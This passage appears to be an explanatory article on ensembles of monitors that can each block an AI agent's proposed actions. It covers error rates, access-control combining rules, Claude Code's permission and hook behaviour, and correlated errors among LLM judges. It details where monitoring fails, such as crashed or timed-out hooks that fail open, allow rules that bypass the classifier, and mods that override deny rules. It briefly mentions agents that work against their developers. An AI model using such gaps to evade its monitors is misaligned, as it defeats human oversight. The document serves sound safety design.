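# Any-Monitor-Can-Block Ensembles for AI Agents

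## What does it mean that any one monitor can block an action?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, may search files, edit some of them and run the tests. At each step, the model writes a proposed action, such as a command or a change to a file, and the other software runs or blocks it. A monitor is a rule, classifier, model or person that judges a proposed action before it runs. A flag is a monitor's judgement that the action should not run as proposed.

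Developers often use several monitors to watch one agent, so they need a rule for combining the monitors' judgements into one decision. Under the any-can-block rule, the system stops an action if at least one monitor flags it.

Many monitors score an action before judging it. A classifier, which is a model trained to sort its inputs into categories, might give each action a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be harmful. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor flags any action that scores above it. At any threshold, the monitor can make two kinds of error. It can block a harmless action (a needless block, or false positive) or allow a harmful one (a miss, or false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases needless blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions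 that it allows.

How often a monitor's blocks are justified depends on its false-positive rate, its miss rate, and the base rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. When the base rate is low, even a monitor with low error rates can be wrong in most of its blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor has a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. The monitor blocks 9 of the 10 harmful actions and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked actions that are harmful, is 9 in 109, or about 8%.

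### One action, three monitors

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete the test accounts from a company's production database, the live one its customers use. The agent proposes a command that deletes every row in the customer table whose email address contains "test".

A fixed rule against deleting whole tables checks the command first. This command deletes rows, so the rule does not flag it. Fixed rules are predictable and take little compute, but they check only the form of a command, not its purpose.

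A classifier then receives the engineer's request along with the command. It gives a score of 0.4, under the threshold of 0.5, because the engineer did ask for a deletion. A real classifier might be stricter. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic, this classifier by default blocks production deployments, migrations (changes to the structure of a live database, for instance) and mass deletion in cloud storage. A user can clear some of these blocks in conversation, but only with a message that names both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

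Last, a colleague on duty reads the command in a prompt on her screen. She flags it because "test" also occurs in "contest" and "greatest", so the command would delete real customers.

### Combining the flags

One of the three monitors has now flagged the action, so whether the rows are deleted depends on how the system combines the monitors' decisions. Under the any-can-block rule, one flag is enough to stop the deletion. Under the all-must-flag rule, the system stops an action only if every monitor flags it, so the deletion would go ahead. Both are special cases of the k-of-n rule, under which the system stops an action if at least k of its n monitors flag it. Any-can-block is k = 1 and all-must-flag is k = n. A majority of three is k = 2, which would also have allowed the deletion. Raising k makes needless blocks rarer but misses more common.

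People also describe the any-can-block rule as "all must approve", and the two descriptions come to the same thing. Write F₁, F₂ and F₃ for the statements that the first, second and third monitor flag the action. Then:

- the action stops if F₁ or F₂ or F₃;
- the action runs if not F₁ and not F₂ and not F₃.

The second line is the negation of the first, by De Morgan's law. Giving one more monitor the power to block is therefore the same as requiring one more approval before any action can run. Likewise, if every monitor must flag an action to block it, any one monitor can approve it. The equivalence is exact only when every monitor either flags or approves, which real monitors do not always do.

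What happens after a flag also matters. Blocking an action prevents it from running, although a person may later release it, letting it run after all. Escalating holds the action until a person or a stronger monitor decides. A warning lets the flagged item through with a caution attached. For example, when one Claude Code agent hands part of its task to another and the classifier flags the second agent's finished work, the first agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top. Logging only makes a record. Anthropic gives an example with two hooks, small programs that a user can have Claude Code run before each action. One writes every command to a file, and the other blocks commands containing a certain kind of forced deletion. When the agent proposes such a deletion, both hooks run, so the command is logged and blocked.

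A monitor can stop an action only by blocking it or escalating it to a person, and an escalated action may be blocked if nobody is there to answer. For example, Claude Code has a mode for unattended use that refuses, with few exceptions, any action that would otherwise have prompted the user. A monitor that checks an action only after it has run can issue warnings and keep logs, but it can't prevent damage such as deleted database rows.

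### The rule in ordinary software

Computer security combined judgements this way well before there were AI agents to monitor. Access control, which determines who may do what to a file, record or service, often has to combine rules from several parties. A company and the person whose data it holds may, for instance, set conflicting terms for disclosing that data. XACML, a standard language for writing access policies, resolves such conflicts with named combining algorithms. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines one called deny-overrides, in which a program evaluates the policies in any order and returns Deny as soon as one of them yields Deny, however many others permit the request. Permit-overrides does the reverse, so a single Permit is enough to allow the request. A draft successor to the standard, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric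 Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps both.

Deny-overrides is also easy to run because the program never has to count votes. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) presents a compact language for writing combination rules. The language can express deny-overrides and all the other standard XACML algorithms, but not majority votes, which require a tally.

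Claude Code applies the same principle to the permission rules that users and their employers write for it. Deny rules block an action, ask rules escalate it to the user, and allow rules let it run without a prompt. Anthropic specifies that Claude Code checks them in that order and that the first match decides, regardless of how specific each rule is. If a deny rule covers every command to Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for the harmless command that lists stored files has no effect. In a firewall, an administrator can usually make such an exception by placing a narrow permission above a broad ban, because, as Li and colleagues note, the first applicable rule in the list decides.

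Claude Code still allows exceptions to a deny rule, but only from the same settings source as the rule. For file paths, a user can deny access to every file whose name ends in ".env" and follow that rule with a marked exception for "sample.env". A project's settings cannot lift a ban that the company's administrators imposed. More generally, a denial at any level of settings overrides permission at every other level.

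Both sides of the rule can apply to a single line of commands. When an agent joins several commands together, Claude Code applies a deny rule if any command matches it, and runs the line without a prompt only if every command is allowed.

No other permission rule can override a deny rule, but some other software can. Users can install add-ons called mods, and on a machine with no centrally managed settings and no business-plan login, a mod can approve an action that a deny rule would block.

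### Silence, errors and timeouts

In the database example, the fixed rule was about whole tables and did not apply to the deletion, so the lack of a flag did not count as approval. XACML has a separate result for rules that do not apply, NotApplicable, alongside Permit and Deny.

Li and colleagues distinguish two ways of requiring agreement. Under weak consensus, a request goes through if at least one policy permits it and none denies it. Under strong consensus, every policy must permit it, so even a policy that does not apply prevents agreement. Strong consensus would be unworkable for most agents, because a rule about deleting tables would have to approve every email the agent sends. A practical any-can-block system therefore treats a monitor that does not apply as having no objection, but it still needs a rule for actions that no monitor covers. XACML leaves this choice to the component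 that enforces decisions. A "deny-biased" component lets a request through only on a Permit, and a "permit-biased" one lets through everything except a Deny.

Claude Code's hooks follow the same distinction. A hook that finishes normally without returning a decision does not block the action, which then goes through the usual permission checks. Even a hook that returns an explicit "allow" cannot override a deny rule.

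A monitor that crashes or takes too long is a harder case, because it might have been about to flag the action. A system fails open if it then lets the action run, and fails closed if it stops the action. Claude Code does both, depending on the monitor. According to Anthropic, a hook that crashes before an action generally does not stop it, and neither does one that reaches its time limit, which is ten minutes by default for the common kind. A safety check with a mistyped file path therefore never runs, and the actions it was meant to stop can go ahead. Users can change this by setting the hook's "onFailure" option to "block". The auto-mode classifier fails closed without any such setting. If Anthropic's server returns no verdict on an action it was due to review, Claude Code denies the action.

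The drawback of failing closed under the any-can-block rule is that an outage in any monitor blocks the action. Three monitors that each fail on one action in a hundred, at different times, would together block about three in a hundred. Escalation is a middle course between blocking an action and allowing it. Claude Code, for example, asks the user when it cannot fully parse a shell command that it might otherwise have treated as read-only.

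XACML's deny-overrides is more discriminating because it tracks what a failed rule could have returned. If a rule that might have denied the request fails and another policy returns Permit, the result is "Indeterminate". If the failed rule could only have permitted the request, the other policy's Permit stands. Li and colleagues objected in 2008 that the version then in force treated any failed policy as a denial, even when the fault lay in a rule that could only have permitted the request. In their example, the 2017 algorithm returns the Permit they argued for. The standard also offers permit-unless-deny, which treats every result except Deny as a Permit, including errors. Both algorithms let any one policy block a request, and they differ only when something fails or no policy applies.

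### The case for the rule

Suppose a company runs three monitors, only one of which can recognise a certain kind of harmful action, and nobody knows which one. That monitor can stop the action alone under the any-can-block rule, but the other two would outvote it under a majority rule. The company does not need to know in advance which monitor to trust, and different monitors can catch different actions. In the database example, the person caught the harmful action. If the agent had proposed deleting the whole table late on a Friday, with a tired colleague approving prompts by habit, the fixed rule might have caught it instead.

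The rule also means the company does not have to put different kinds of judgement on a common scale. It could not sensibly add together a pattern match, a score of 0.4 and a colleague's hunch about email addresses. Any-can-block only requires that each be reduced to a flag or no flag.

Researchers in AI control, a field that plans for agents that may work against their developers, have proposed the rule for this reason.

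The guarantee depends on three conditions. First, the sound monitor has to see the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, an allow rule usually approves a matching action before it reaches the classifier. Second, the monitor's flag has to block or escalate the action, because a warning alone doesn't stop it. Third, the system can't let an action through when a monitor times out, because that monitor may be the only sound one.

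A harmless action also runs only if no monitor blocks it, so one over-sensitive monitor can hold up useful work even if the others are accurate. Each added monitor causes more needless blocks, but the increase is smaller when its mistakes overlap with those of the other monitors.

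## How do the monitors' errors combine?

Whether three monitors are much safer than one depends on how often they make mistakes on the same actions. The calculation is easiest when errors are independent, meaning that knowing one monitor has wrongly flagged a harmless action, or missed a harmful one, does not change the odds that another has made the same mistake. Real monitors seldom behave this way, but the calculation gives a baseline for judging them.

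### Independent errors

Under the any-can-block rule, a harmless action runs only if every monitor lets it through, and a harmful action runs only if every monitor misses it. Suppose there are n monitors with independent errors, and monitor i has a false-positive rate fᵢ and a miss rate mᵢ. The system as a whole then has:

- a false-positive rate F = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ);
- a miss rate M = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

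*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives equivalent formulas for groups of sensors that jointly decide whether a signal is present. Engineers in that field call any-can-block the OR rule and all-must-flag the AND rule. All-must-flag swaps the formulas, so the false-positive rates multiply and the miss rate is 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) … (1 − mₙ). For a k-of-n rule with identical monitors, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. The ensemble's false-positive rate F is the probability of at least k flags when each monitor flags with probability f, and its miss rate M is the probability of fewer than k flags when each monitor flags with probability 1 − m.

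Take three monitors that each flag 2% of harmless actions and miss 20% of harmful ones:

| Rule | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 2% | 20% |
| Any-can-block | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Two-of-three | 0.12% | 10.4% |
| All-must-flag | 0.0008% | 48.8% |

The two-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single monitor. But it misses about one harmful action in ten, while any-can-block misses one in 125.

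Small false-positive rates roughly add up, while miss rates multiply. A fourth monitor of the same quality would raise the any-can-block false-positive rate from 5.9% to 7.8% and cut the miss rate from 0.8% to 0.16%. Each further monitor adds nearly as many needless blocks as the last, but prevents fewer misses because fewer remain.

Even a very low false-positive rate can make a needless block likely over a long session. Suppose each monitor flags one harmless action in a thousand, and an agent takes 200 harmless actions while fixing a bug. With one monitor, the chance of at least one needless block is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. With three monitors under any-can-block, it is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45%. These figures assume that errors are independent between actions as well as between monitors. An agent that keeps running the same kind of command may instead be needlessly blocked repeatedly or not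 at all. The average number of needless blocks per session, 0.2 with one monitor and 0.6 with three, doesn't depend on errors being independent between actions.

### The same false-positive rate for every rule

The rules in the table above block very different amounts of harmless work, so any-can-block misses less partly because it blocks more. It is fairer to set the same overall false-positive rate for every rule and then compare the misses. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. Kallas explains that it requires a limit on the rate of one type of error, but not the base rate or how harmful each type of error is.

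Suppose a developer accepts an overall false-positive rate of 1%. A single monitor may then flag 1% of harmless actions. If there are three independent monitors and any of them can block, each may flag only 0.33% of harmless actions, so the developer must raise every monitor's threshold. Under the two-of-three rule, one false flag isn't enough to block an action, so each monitor may flag 5.9% of harmless actions and the developer can set its threshold lower than for a single monitor.

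To see what this does to misses, suppose that each monitor gives every action a score. Its scores for harmless actions follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores for the harmful actions it can recognise have the same spread but a mean of 2.5. A harmful action that it cannot recognise scores like a harmless one. One monitor used alone needs a threshold of 2.33 to keep false positives at 1%. Each monitor needs 2.71 under any-can-block and only 1.56 under two-of-three. The developer could also average the three scores and block any action whose average exceeds 1.34. All three set-ups then block 1% of harmless actions, and these are the shares of harmful actions that they miss:

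| Monitors able to recognise the harm | Any-can-block | Two-of-three | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Two | 34% | 30% | 29% |
| Only one | 58% | 91% | 81% |

If all three monitors can recognise the harm, any-can-block is the worst of the three combining rules. A harmful action that scores 2 with every monitor is very suspicious, since few harmless actions would score that high with all of them. Averaging and the vote both catch it, but under any-can-block it falls below all three thresholds and runs.

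If only one monitor can recognise the harm, the ranking changes. The other two scores lower the average, and the vote needs a second flag, which can only come by chance. Any-can-block still does poorly, missing 58%, but a developer who doesn't know in advance which monitor to trust has no better option. Picking one of the three at random and giving it the whole 1% would miss about 80%. Picking the right one would miss 43%, so not knowing which monitor to trust adds 15 percentage points to the miss rate.

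The any-monitor-can-block rule suits specialised monitors that each recognise a kind of harm the others miss. When several general-purpose monitors look for the same thing, voting or averaging their scores works better at the same false-positive rate.

Not knowing how the monitors' errors combine reduces detection more as the number of monitors grows. If ten monitors share the 1% evenly, each may flag only 0.1% of harmless actions, and the ensemble misses 72% of the harmful actions that only one can recognise. But the developer can divide the allowance unevenly. A narrow fixed rule, such as one against deleting whole tables, may almost never flag a harmless action, so it leaves most of the allowance for classifiers that need it.

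These figures assume that scores are bell-shaped, and any-can-block relies on that assumption more than a vote does. Its thresholds sit far out in the tail, where a few odd but harmless actions can push a monitor's false-positive rate well past its allowance. The tail is also hard to measure, because at a false-positive rate of 0.33%, a developer has to collect about 3,000 harmless actions to observe ten needless flags.

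### Weighing the flags

Counting flags treats them all as equally informative. A developer who knows each monitor's miss rate mᵢ and false-alarm rate fᵢ can do better by computing the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the observed pattern of flags would be if the action were harmful than if it were harmless. Chair and Varshney worked out the rule for independent yes-or-no decisions. A flag from monitor i multiplies the ratio by (1 − mᵢ)/fᵢ, and the absence of a flag multiplies it by mᵢ/(1 − fᵢ). The system blocks the action if the product exceeds a threshold, which depends on the base rate and on how much worse a miss is than a needless block.

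For the monitors with f = 2% and m = 20%, each flag multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by 40, and each monitor that doesn't flag the action multiplies them by about 0.2. When only one of three monitors flags an action, the other two nearly cancel the flag, and the odds rise by a factor of about 1.7. If one proposed action in a thousand is harmful, only about one in 600 of the actions with a single flag is harmful. When two of the three monitors flag an action, the odds rise by a factor of about 330, and a quarter of such actions are harmful.

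Specialised monitors give a different result. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of harm, and each monitor catches 80% of a different kind but flags the other two no more often than it flags harmless actions. The monitors' errors are then no longer independent across all harmful actions, so multiplying the factors would give the wrong answer. Direct calculation gives a likelihood ratio of about 13 when only one monitor flags an action, and one in 75 such actions is harmful. The lack of flags from the other two monitors is weak evidence that the action is harmless, because a monitor that cannot recognise a kind of harm would usually not flag it anyway. If a second monitor also flags the action, the ratio only doubles.

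*Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) states that Chair and Varshney's rule is the best possible when the decisions are independent given whether the event is present, and their error probabilities are known. Counting votes is equivalent only if all the monitors have the same error rates. Even the best rule for combining yes-or-no decisions can do worse than one that uses the original scores, because a flag does not record how far the score was above the threshold.

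The second condition is harder to meet for AI agents. A developer can estimate a false-positive rate from ordinary use, where nearly every action is harmless. Estimating a miss rate requires many examples of the harm, and for rare or new kinds of harm there may be none. A developer can use an any-can-block rule without estimating the miss rate, but then can't know how well the rule works.

### What holds without independence

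Some limits hold however the monitors' errors overlap:

- F is at least the highest individual false-positive rate, and at most the sum of them all.
- M is at most the lowest individual miss rate.

If the thresholds stay fixed, adding a monitor therefore never increases misses or reduces needless blocks. For the three monitors above, the limits are 2% and 6% for the false-positive rate, and 0% and 20% for the miss rate. The rates under independence were 5.9% and 0.8%, close to the highest possible false-positive rate and the lowest possible miss rate.

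In this example, a developer who wrongly assumes the monitors err independently will overestimate the rate of needless blocks by at most a factor of three, but could underestimate the rate of misses by up to a factor of 25. If the three monitors were copies of one another, the system would block 2% of harmless actions and miss 20% of harmful ones, just as one monitor would.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

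The best-known test of independence comes from software engineering. In multi-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each result. Its advocates had assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran each on the same million randomly generated inputs and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

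The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them, so the second would have been useless as a backup for the first.

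About half of all the faults turned up in more than one program, and some of these came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in the limited precision of the program. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since they had rewritten it after an earlier team ran into ambiguities in its own version.

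Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment covered only one small program and that most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. They concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Advocates of the method answered that a stricter development process would make shared faults rarer, and pointed to experiments of their own with different results. Fifteen years later, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the debate in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). They found clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability to some extent, but concluded that assumptions of independence were "not tenable". Someone therefore has to measure how much the versions' failures overlap in each system, which they considered hard. The question has recently become practical again because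 language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

### Some actions are hard for every monitor

Programs can still fail on the same inputs when their programmers never talked to each other and trained differently. A 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee explains these shared failures by the difficulty of the inputs. In the notation of *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, and this probability is higher for some inputs than for others.

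For monitors, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen monitor misses the harmful action x. If a developer picks two monitors independently, the probability that both miss it is θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

M = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The first term is the miss rate under independence. The second is positive unless every harmful action is equally hard to recognise. So even monitors built by different people who had no contact with each other will miss the same actions more often than they would if their errors were independent.

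The effect can be large. Suppose a fifth of harmful actions are hard, and each monitor misses 80% of these and 5% of the rest, which are easy. Every monitor then has an overall miss rate of 20%, as before. But three monitors together miss 10% of harmful actions and ten miss about 2%, and in both cases almost all the missed actions are hard. If all actions were equally hard and the monitors' errors were independent, three monitors would miss 0.8% and ten would miss one in ten million.

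Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that different methods produce, so that an input can be hard for one kind and easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties for two kinds of monitor, then

M = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + (covariance of θ_A and θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair misses fewer harmful actions than it would if the monitors' errors were independent. Suppose a fixed rule misses 5% of one half of harmful actions and 35% of the other half, and a classifier does the reverse. Each misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss 4% of harmful actions. If their misses are instead independent within each half, both miss only 1.75%. Any-can-block therefore suits specialised monitors, because they miss different kinds of actions.

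Antivirus products provide real data on detectors built by separate companies. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) studied 1,599 malicious programs that had attacked a network of decoy computers. They submitted each program daily, for up to 30 days, to the detection engines of 32 antivirus products. In their simplest set-up, a sample counted as detected if any engine raised an alarm, which is the any-can-block rule. They also studied majority votes. No engine detected every sample, although the best missed fewer than one submission in 3,000. The group's analysis of the same data in *Diversity for Security* suggested significant gains from using more than one engine.

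The samples also varied in difficulty, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes. For the ten best engines, at least three-quarters of the samples posed almost no difficulty. Yet the hardest sample went undetected by these engines at least half the time, and removing the weaker engines barely changed that. The study leaves a large gap for the present question because every sample was malicious. It measured how much an extra engine adds to detection, but not how many harmless files that engine would have blocked.

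### Shared errors among language models

Many monitors for AI agents are language models, and companies often build these from similar data by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that replacing each monitor with a better one could make their remaining mistakes more alike.

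The quantity that matters here is how often two monitors are wrong on the same action. Agreement on a wrong answer is not quite the right measure, because a monitor can only flag an action or not, so two monitors that are both wrong about it always agree.

Kohli (2026) measured this more directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if most of 100 people had given it. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, because many were ambiguous. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

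The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. Kohli used this average to calculate an effective number of independent votes, with a standard formula from survey statistics. For k models with an average correlation ρ, the number is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which is 2.18 for the nine models. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

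That figure describes votes and averages, not the value of an any-can-block ensemble. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%, but at least one model was right on 94.9%. If the pairs had been harmful actions and each error a miss, any-can-block would have cut the misses from 28% for the best model to about 5%. However, all nine models were right on only 29% of the pairs. If the pairs had been harmless actions and each error a needless flag, the rule would have blocked 71% of them. No developer would deploy monitors with such high error rates, but with better monitors the rule still reduces misses and increases needless blocks, by smaller amounts.

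Suppose two monitors each have the earlier error rates, flagging 2% of harmless actions and missing 20% of harmful ones, and that both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.39 between the monitors. If each monitor errs with probability p and the correlation is ρ, the probability that both err is p² + ρp(1 − p). Under any-can-block, adding the second monitor therefore cuts missed harmful actions from 20% to 10%, compared with 4% if the errors were independent. It raises the share of harmless actions blocked from 2% to 3.2%, compared with 4.0% under independence.

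How difficult people found the pairs explained little of the overlap in the models' errors in Kohli's experiment. Disagreement among the 100 people about each pair accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have achieved. A finer breakdown raised the figure to 13.5%. The models also shared a bias toward "contradiction", which made up about half of their answers when all nine were wrong but was the right answer for only a sixth of the pairs. A person who checks which actions look difficult may therefore miss those that are difficult for language models.

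Models also made correlated errors in other 2026 studies, but the strength of the correlation varied widely with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models that judged which of two answers was better, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three leading models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Forecasts are a special case because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. None of these studies had the models judge an agent's proposed actions, so the exact numbers may not apply to monitors.

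The common advice to use models from different companies may help less than it seems to. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measures how often two models accept the same false claim, which is the nearest equivalent to two monitors missing the same harm. Under one method of reading the models' judgements, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families. Under another method, pairs from different families had the higher rate. Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer would therefore gain far more from testing particular pairs of monitors on the same harmful actions than from choosing them by company.

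### AgentTrust: rules plus a language-model judge

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) measured both kinds of error before and after adding a second monitor to a system for AI agents. The first monitor checks each proposed action, such as a shell command or a network request, against 170 written rules and a list of suspicious patterns. The second is a language model, DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge. If the rules block an action, it stays blocked. Otherwise the judge gives a verdict and the system applies the stricter of the two, so either monitor can block an action alone.

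Yang tried the rules, the judge and the combination on two sets of test actions, one of 300 and one of 630. The last column below shows the rates that the formulas for independent errors would predict from the first two:

| | Rules alone | Judge alone | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, 300 actions | 2.3% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| False positives, 630 actions | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 5.2% |
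| Misses, 300 actions | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Misses, 630 actions | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Adding the judge cut misses to about a seventh of their previous level on the first set and about a twentieth on the second. False positives roughly quadrupled on the first set and more than doubled on the second. These increases were slightly smaller than predicted for independent errors, as expected if the two monitors sometimes flag the same harmless action.

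The combination's miss rates look several times higher than they would be if the monitors erred independently, but each rate is based on a single miss. Of the 129 actions that the system should block in the first set, the rules missed seven and the combination missed one. Of the 344 such actions in the second set, the rules missed 22 and the combination again missed one. If the errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be less than one in each set, and one miss is too few to tell a real overlap from chance.

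The false-positive rates also include warnings, which do not stop an action, so the share of harmless actions that the system held up may be lower than 9.0% and 4.8%. The rules also had an advantage on the larger set because Yang added new rules after seeing which actions in that set the old ones had missed.

Many of the judge's false positives were routine but slightly unusual commands, such as copying files to a staging server, where developers try out software before release. Yang attributes them to missing context, since the judge had no information about the project's policies or which servers were for testing. In a small trial on the first set, he consulted the judge only when the rules had already issued a warning or asked for a review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added only about 30% as many false positives. But with this setup, the judge can no longer stop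 harmful actions that the rules allow outright.

Yang's comparisons also include two extreme monitors. A list of 50 forbidden patterns flagged none of the 133 harmless actions in the first set, but missed 88% of the dangerous ones. It would be a poor monitor alone and of little use in a vote, but in an any-can-block ensemble it could improve detection while adding almost no needless blocks, provided it flagged some dangerous actions that the others missed. Yang also adapted NeMo Guardrails, software for keeping chatbots within set limits, to judge actions with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model. This monitor missed none of the dangerous actions but flagged 96% of the harmless ones. An any-can-block ensemble that included it would block at least 96% of the same harmless actions, however accurate the other monitors were.

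## When is one more monitor worth its false alarms?

Adding a language-model judge to Yang's rules reduced misses but raised false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on how rare harmful actions are. A developer should add a monitor if the expected harm it prevents outweighs its extra needless blocks, its running cost and the delay it adds.

Write b for the base rate, H for the average cost of a miss and C for the average cost of a needless block. Averaged over all proposed actions, the monitor is worth adding if

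b × H × (fall in M) > (1 − b) × C × (rise in F) + running cost + cost of delay,

where M and F are the miss rate and false-positive rate of the whole ensemble. Only the changes in M and F count, so even an excellent monitor is worth little if the others already catch the same harms.

Suppose one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a miss costs $2,000 on average, and a needless block costs $2, or a minute or two of an engineer's time. Each monitor again flags 2% of harmless actions and misses 20% of harmful ones, with independent errors. Under the any-can-block rule, errors then cost the following amounts per 1,000 actions:

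| Monitors | Needless blocks | Misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| One | $40 | $400 | $440 |
| Two | $79 | $80 | $159 |
| Three | $117 | $16 | $133 |
| Four | $155 | $3 | $158 |

The third monitor prevents $64 of harm and causes $38 of needless blocks. A fourth would cause another $38 of needless blocks but prevent only $13 of harm.

### What a needless block costs

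The $2 figure covers only a brief interruption, and many needless blocks cost more because the agent usually has to try something else. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automated check blocks risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". If the blocked action was harmless, that search wastes time and compute, and the new route may be worse.

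Escalation makes the task wait for a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who has to approve every command and file change can't start a large task and walk away. An agent may also abandon the task, which wastes the work it has done. A block can cause harm too, for instance if the agent has removed the old version of a program and a monitor then stops it from installing the new one.

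False alarms may do the most harm by leading users to switch the monitors off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that disables all permission prompts, which some users choose because they are tired of clicking "approve". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent even more freedom. Users may do this because they trust the agent as well as because the prompts annoy them, so the figure doesn't show how many would turn monitors off because of needless blocks.

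In the example, a third monitor cuts the miss rate from 4% to 0.8%. But if its extra needless blocks lead users to switch off all the monitors for just 3.3% of actions, and those actions are as likely to be harmful as any others, the overall miss rate ends up slightly above 4%, so adding the third monitor makes the system less safe.

### Organisations that accept or reject projects

Economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a similar trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984). To learn how the structure of a company or an economy affects its mistakes, they compared two ways of screening projects. A "hierarchy" accepts only the projects that every level approves. A "polyarchy" accepts any project that at least one unit approves. If screeners never made mistakes, both would choose the same projects. When screeners are fallible, hierarchies reject more good projects and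 polyarchies accept more bad ones.

If the projects in Sah and Stiglitz's model are an agent's proposed actions and the levels are monitors, a hierarchy corresponds to the any-can-block rule and a polyarchy to the all-must-flag rule. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible, but they were considering investments. A bad investment may lose no more than a good one earns, whereas a deleted database can do far more harm than a needless block.

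Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) gives a simple test for whether to require a second approval. It is worth requiring only if the projects on which two screeners would disagree lose money on average, because otherwise the organisation should accept those projects anyway.

Two of the monitors in the example disagree on 3.9% of harmless actions and 32% of harmful ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, they disagree on about 39 harmless actions for every 0.32 harmful ones, a ratio of roughly 122 to 1. Ignoring running costs, the second monitor is worth having if a miss does more than 122 times as much harm as a needless block.

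### The optimal number of monitors

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to any number of levels. It uses three quantities:

- p₁ is the chance that one screener approves a good project. For a monitor, this is 1 minus the false-positive rate.
- p₂ is the chance that one screener approves a bad project. For a monitor, this is the miss rate.
- β is the relative weight of accepting bad projects. It equals the share of bad projects times the loss from each, divided by the share of good projects times the gain from each. For an agent, that is bH / ((1 − b)C).

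A hierarchy of n levels accepts a good project with probability p₁ⁿ and a bad one with probability p₂ⁿ. If evaluation costs nothing, the best n is the one that maximises

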